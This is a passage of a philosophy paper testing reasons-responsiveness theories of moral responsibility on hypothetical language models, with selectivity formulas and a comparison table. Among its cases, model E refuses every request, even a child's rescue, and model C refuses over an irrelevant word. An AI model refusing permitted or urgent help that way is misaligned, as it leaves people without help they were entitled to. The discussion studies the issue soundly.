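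Since there are infinitely many possible scenarios, we also have to decide how much each one counts, and model D shows that this choice can change whether a model is reactive enough. The restraining order raises D's probability of refusal by 0.85, but only when the user writes "flat". Suppose that nine in ten British users write "flat" but only one in twenty American users does. D then acts on the order in about 77 per cent of British cases and 4 per cent of American ones. With p set at one half, D would be reactive enough if we counted only British users, but not if we counted only American ones.

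One could also require the mechanism to respond to reasons often enough on actual occasions, over some period of its history, instead of on imagined ones. The motive is that blame seems to depend partly on what an agent actually does, not just on what it would do in other possible worlds. Fred's ten years indoors would count heavily against him. A language model would have a far longer record than any person, with perhaps millions of conversations a day.

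But a record depends partly on luck. Someone who has never faced temptation has no record of resisting it, and neither does a newly released model. We might also want the record to show that the agent learns from its mistakes. A model whose weights stay fixed can learn from them only within a conversation, so any lasting improvement would come from its developers retraining it.

### How near the reaction is

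Fischer suggested another repair in 2006, when he considered Mele's proposal to strengthen the condition so that Fred fails it. Fischer imagines "spheres of responsiveness" around the actual situation, and says that reactions in the outer spheres would not necessarily show enough responsiveness. In symbols, where d(w) is the distance of a scenario from the actual one and k is the border,

for some w: d(w) ≤ k, S(w), M(w), R(w) and A(w).

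He leaves the border undrawn, because it may be hard to say exactly how strong an urge has to be before it excuses someone.

Coates and Swenson use nearness to measure degrees of responsibility. In their example, Marcia and Thomas each promise to collect you from the airport and fail to come. Marcia is depressed and has trouble getting off the couch, while Thomas wants to watch a film he has already seen many times. Both would have left home to claim a million dollars or escape a fire, so both are weakly reactive. But Thomas would also have left if he had felt slightly less lazy or if the television had been worse. The nearest scenario in which he leaves is close to the actual one, while Marcia's is distant, so Coates and Swenson conclude that he is more responsible.

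They explain nearness as overall similarity. A world with one more blade of grass on a lawn is very close to ours, and one where the law of gravity fails is not. They admit we can't calculate similarity by counting differences. To handle Frankfurt's cases, they compare only the causal sequences that lead to the action, so a device in someone's brain that never intervenes doesn't make that person less responsible.

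This account fits Marcia and Thomas well, but it gives strange results for language models. If "apartment" were replaced with "flat", a change about as trivial as adding a blade of grass, D would have refused because of the restraining order. D therefore counts as highly reactive, and as more responsible than Marcia. The order changes model A's decision in only about one run in fifty, but even A would have refused because of it given a different random number. In general, the more easily trivial changes alter a model's decisions, the closer it is to a scenario in which it acts well.

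Coates and Swenson could reply that the word makes a big difference to how D decides, so the two scenarios aren't similar. But if a difference is large whenever it changes the decision, Thomas's worse television programme is a large difference too. A measure that separates D from Thomas would have to depend on whether the change makes sense as an influence on the agent.

Nearness isn't quite the same as mildness either. A fire that starts with one spark in a socket is a small departure from the actual world, but it gives Fred an extreme reason to leave. Fischer's remark about the strength of urges suggests that he means mildness. If so, the distance d should measure how strong an incentive the agent needs, not how much the world has to change.

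### Which reason the agent reacts to

Another approach restricts which reasons count. Waller refines weak reactivity in response to Fred by distinguishing weakly from strongly sufficient reasons. One could draw such a distinction by margin, so that a weakly sufficient reason only just outweighs the opposing reasons and a strongly sufficient one outweighs them by far. If we then required a reaction to at least one weakly sufficient reason, Fred's reaction to the fire would no longer qualify him. The shoplifter would still qualify if a friend's disapproving look could stop him.

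This way of drawing the distinction has a loophole, because a weak reason can have a strong effect. Suppose Fred is terrified of wasps. A single wasp in the living room is at most a weakly sufficient reason to step outside, but it might frighten him more than the street does. He would then go outside and meet the requirement, although he is no more able to attend the wedding than before.

In Todd and Tognazzini's example, Tony slaps you, and he sees everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. The case suggests looking at the reason the agent actually had. Fischer and Ravizza might say that this pattern of recognition makes no sense, so Tony lacks regular receptivity and isn't responsible. Todd and Tognazzini answer that the same mechanism operates when he slaps Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason. If the mechanism fails the test, Tony isn't responsible for slapping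 Jessica either, and if it passes, he is responsible for slapping you.

Todd and Tognazzini consider whether receptivity to one reason might bring receptivity to every other, but this would rule out blind spots that people seem to have. More plausibly, someone who can recognise one reason can recognise all reasons of the same type. If a friend admits that he should have kept a promise to Jim, but says he can't see why he should have kept one to Jill, we would suspect him of being stubborn. Yet someone could be blind to a whole type, such as every reason to do with pain, while recognising all the others. Todd and Tognazzini therefore add a separate condition that the same mechanism must recognise the actual reason in at least one scenario.

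They apply this condition only to recognition, because Fischer and Ravizza's doctrine that reactivity is all of a piece leaves no room for a similar gap in action. Without the doctrine, we can imagine a man who knows that your pain is a reason not to slap you but can't act on it, although he can act on the same sort of reason when anyone else is involved. To exclude him, we could extend the condition to reactivity. Where r is the actual reason,

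for some w: w contains r, M(w), and the agent recognises r and does otherwise for r.

This condition improves on the one-scenario rule by making the evidence relevant to the action being judged. The shoplifter's response to a guard no longer shows that he is reactive enough. There has to be a scenario in which he puts the goods back because stealing is wrong, perhaps on a day when he wants them less. But the condition still requires only one scenario, so A and D satisfy it as easily as they satisfy weak reactivity.

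### Whether the reactions make sense

*Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues that responsibility requires "regular reasons-responsiveness", a much stronger level of control than Fischer and Ravizza's. Brink and Nelkin also see no good reason to set a higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. They ask why, if one reaction proved a general power to react, one act of recognition wouldn't prove a general power to recognise.

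We could remove the difference by applying the imaginary interview to what agents do as well as to what they recognise. This would exclude D but not Fred or the shoplifter, whose failures to act on their reasons have an obvious explanation.

The explanation has to come from the agent's point of view. An engineer might discover that D's training data contained many harmless questions about apartments, which would explain the failure without making sense of it as a choice. Similarly, a doctor can explain a seizure without finding any reason for which the patient moved.

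The verdict on Model C is less clear. If the pattern covers only its responses to sufficient reasons, C does well. But C also refuses many requests merely because the user wrote "apartment", and an interviewer who asked about these refusals would get no sensible answer.

### Causes instead of scenarios

In *Replies to critics*, Sartorio (2018) defends a theory from her book *Causation and Free Will* on which freedom depends entirely on the actual causes of an action, including absences of reasons. When Randy, a conscientious driver, moves off at a green light, he responds to the light and the road ahead, but also to the fact that no other car is about to run the red light and no siren is sounding. Even if a neuroscientist had stood ready to force him to advance, Randy would still have responded to all this when he chose to drive on.

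Sartorio accepts that the reasons and absences that cause an action must form an understandable pattern, since an agent might otherwise be out of touch with reality. She also allows that facts about other scenarios may help determine what caused what, but she thinks they matter to an agent's freedom only in this indirect way.

She applies the theory to carelessness with a case in which she steps on your foot without noticing. If she would have done so even with you yelling and a flashing sign pointing to your foot, she wasn't able to respond to reasons of that kind. If she was able to, she argues, the actual causes must reflect this, for example because she was responding in part to the absence of a flashing sign.

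Suppose model B explains how to open the lock despite the restraining order, but would have refused if the user had mentioned a plan to kill the tenant. The absence of such a plan helped cause B's compliance, so B was still responding to reasons in Sartorio's sense. If the word "apartment" stops D from responding to any consideration about danger, the absence of a worse danger did not help cause D's compliance, so D was not responding to reasons in this sense. It can do so when the user writes "flat". The theory thus allows different verdicts on different actions by the same agent, as Todd and Tognazzini wanted for Tony.

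Fred is harder to classify because the absence of a fire helps keep him at home, but it may be almost the only absence he responds to, and Sartorio doesn't say how wide the range must be. Her theory also doesn't make models easier to study, since researchers would still have to add a reason and see what happened to discover whether its absence helped cause a decision.

### Selectivity

An agent might react strongly to reasons and also react strongly to everything else, as model C does. We could exclude it with a requirement of selectivity. Let a be the alternative action, such as refusing, x the original prompt, r a sufficient reason and e an irrelevant edit. The requirement has two thresholds, δ for the reason effect and ε for the effect of the irrelevant edit:

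P(a | x + r) − P(a | x) ≥ δ

|P(a | x + e) − P(a | x)| ≤ ε.

If δ is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, model B passes, while A fails the first test and C fails the second.

D, however, passes both tests. Its reason effect is 0.85 when the user writes "flat", and without the restraining order its probability of refusal is 0.05 whichever word the user chooses. The word matters only when the order is there. We therefore need to test the irrelevant edit on the prompt that contains the reason as well:

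|P(a | x + r + e) − P(a | x + r)| ≤ ε.

For D this difference is 0.85, so D fails. The extra test also matters in practice, because an experiment with irrelevant edits only to the original prompts would miss every model like D.

Nobody seems to have defended selectivity as a condition on responsibility, though it resembles the two tests in List's account of control. Researchers could measure it from outputs alone, unlike most of the other requirements. But it can't replace the clause about acting for the reason, because a model that responded only to the words "court order" could satisfy it.

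### The requirements applied to the same cases

The table shows which agents meet each requirement. "E" is a model that refuses every request, even when a tenant has locked a small child inside and needs to know how to open the door. The entries depend on the assumptions that an added restraining order raises a model's probability of refusal only because the model recognises it as a reason, and that the shoplifter has sometimes resisted temptation because stealing is wrong. The minimum proportion is one half, and the thresholds for selectivity are 0.5 and 0.1.

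| Requirement | Coin-flipper | A | B | C | D | Fred | Shoplifter | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scenario | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proportion | No | No | Yes | Yes | Varies | No | Varies | No |
| Record over time | No | No | Yes | Yes | Varies | No | Varies | No |
| Nearness | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Weakly sufficient reason | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
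| Actual reason | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Pattern | No | No | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Actual causes | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Selectivity | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Varies | No |

The coin-flipper and E already fail the one-scenario rule, so they give us no reason to strengthen it. The requirements based on nearness, weakly sufficient reasons and the actual reason have almost identical results. They exclude Fred and still include the shoplifter, but they also include every erratic model. The pattern requirement includes Fred and excludes D.

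Selectivity is the only requirement that clearly excludes Fred, C and D, but it may also exclude the shoplifter. We could instead combine two requirements, such as an understandable pattern of action and at least one reaction to the actual reason. Together they would exclude A, D and probably Fred while keeping B and the shoplifter. This avoids percentages, but it leaves C unsettled and relies on an interviewer's judgement.

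### Weakness of will and rare errors

Requiring people to act on their reasons some minimum proportion of the time risks excusing those who seldom do. Suppose one man gives in to the temptation to steal four times in ten and another eight times in ten. If the minimum is half, the first is responsible for his thefts and the second isn't, so a thief could gain an excuse by stealing more often.

Brink and Nelkin try to avoid this by basing responsibility on having a capacity, not on using it. They point out that we don't excuse weak-willed people, because they could have acted better. But Brink and Nelkin also measure the capacity by what someone would do in other scenarios, and they leave open whether the capacity consists in these facts or explains them. If it consists in them, the frequent thief has less of the capacity and a better excuse. If the capacity explains the facts, his thefts are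 only evidence about it, and he might have it in full but hardly ever use it. The requirement itself would then include no minimum proportion.

Someone's history can also remove the excuse. Coates and Swenson discuss a racist who can no longer recognise certain moral reasons because he has repeatedly chosen to think hateful thoughts. They don't think this reduces his responsibility much, since he is responsible for his own insensitivity. We could say the same of a thief who has weakened his own self-control. We can rarely say it of a language model, because its developers chose the training that made it erratic.

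Highly reliable agents raise a different problem. In *The fallibility paradox* (2019), the philosopher Chandra Sripada imagines a woman who performs a fairly demanding psychological task over a long series of trials. She is deeply committed to doing her best, and her psychological processes are so reliable that she responds to reasons on every trial. But like any human, she will inevitably make a few errors. The theory seems to make her responsible for them, which is hard to accept.

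Suppose that she makes one error in a thousand trials. Over ten thousand trials, the chance that she makes at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

Stronger reactivity requirements don't exempt her, because she meets any required proportion up to 99.9 per cent and her errors don't indicate a strange pattern. Only a requirement of perfect reliability would exempt her, and it would exempt every weak-willed wrongdoer too. One could reply that her errors come from a different mechanism that doesn't respond to reasons. But unless we can identify that mechanism independently, we could use the same reply to excuse any lapse.

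The woman was trying to get it right when she made her error, whereas the shoplifter was not trying to be honest. None of the requirements in the table measures this difference. It also matters for language models, because random sampling makes rare errors almost inevitable. A model that refused 999 of every 1,000 requests it had good reason to refuse could meet all the requirements and still, by chance, help with the remaining one. Its high reliability wouldn't show that it was responsible for that answer.

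### Where to set the thresholds

The values of 0.5 and 0.1 are arbitrary, and different ones would move the shoplifter across the line. We could avoid part of the problem by treating responsibility as a matter of degree. Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, starts from the idea that an action is free to the extent that the agent was sensitive to the reasons for or against it. Coates and Swenson also think that responsibility comes in degrees, but they still accept a minimum that agents must reach to be responsible at all, so we still have to say where that minimum is.

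Brink and Nelkin draw the line using the principle that we may blame or punish someone only if that person had a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. They find the same idea in criminal law. The old English M'Naghten rule excuses people who couldn't tell right from wrong, whereas the American Model Penal Code also covers people who, because of a mental disease or defect, lack "substantial capacity" to conform their conduct to the law. For threats, the Code's test is whether a person of "reasonable firmness" would have been unable to resist. These standards don't need a percentage, because they compare the defendant with what we can fairly expect of an ordinary person.

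Fairness also gives us some reason to limit the effects of irrelevant edits. If the word "apartment" stops D from acting on what it recognises, D has no fair opportunity to refuse on that occasion. The same argument doesn't apply to C's needless refusals, which show that C is easily disturbed but don't prevent it from refusing when the user mentions the order. So fairness more clearly supports a limit on edits that block a response to reasons than a limit on all irrelevant edits.

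A strict limit could exclude most people too. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options described how many people would be saved, 72 per cent chose the certain outcome over the gamble. When a second group read the same outcomes described as deaths, only 22 per cent did. Because different people answered each version, we can't say how much any one person's choice would have changed, but the average shift of 50 percentage points is five times the limit of 0.1.

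We don't usually conclude that these people weren't responsible for their choices. One could restrict selectivity to cases where the right decision is clear, since wording affects people most when the options are finely balanced. This would also fit the models, whose verdicts van Nuenen and Sachdeva found least stable in unclear cases. D would still fail, because the danger to the tenant is a clear reason to refuse.

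### Whether AI needs its own standard

The scale at which language models are used doesn't justify applying selectivity to them and the one-scenario rule to people. A popular model answers so many questions that even a lapse in one conversation in a million might happen several times a day, so the company that runs it has good reason to demand very steady behaviour. That is a reason not to release an erratic model, but it doesn't show that the model isn't responsible. We also expect a car's brakes to be more reliable than its driver, and we don't think brakes can be blamed.

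A better argument is that if the threshold exists to protect agents from unfair blame and punishment, its level might depend on how much these harm them. Blame can hurt a person, but we don't know whether it can hurt a language model. If it can't, the model might not need the protection of a high threshold. However, models would then count as responsible more easily than people, which is the opposite of what the critic of weak reactivity wants. There would also be less point in calling models responsible, since when we resent someone, we usually assume they can care about it.

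The law uses different standards for different purposes. Brink and Nelkin suggest that some psychopaths might be criminally responsible without being morally responsible, because recognising what the law forbids may be easier than recognising what is morally wrong. A legislature could also create a special legal status for AI systems with its own test of reliability. But these standards differ because they apply to different kinds of responsibility. If we ask whether people and models are responsible in the same sense, as appropriate targets of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, we need a relevant difference between them to justify different conditions. A difference in what they are made of isn't enough, at least on a theory that assesses mechanisms by how they respond to reasons.

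We can still require different evidence that people and models meet the same condition. If the shoplifter would put the goods back when he saw a guard, we can use our extensive experience with human deliberation to judge what else might stop him. We know much less about how far one reaction generalises in a language model. If D refuses because of a restraining order on a flat, we can't assume it will also refuse when the user says "apartment", so we would have to test both.
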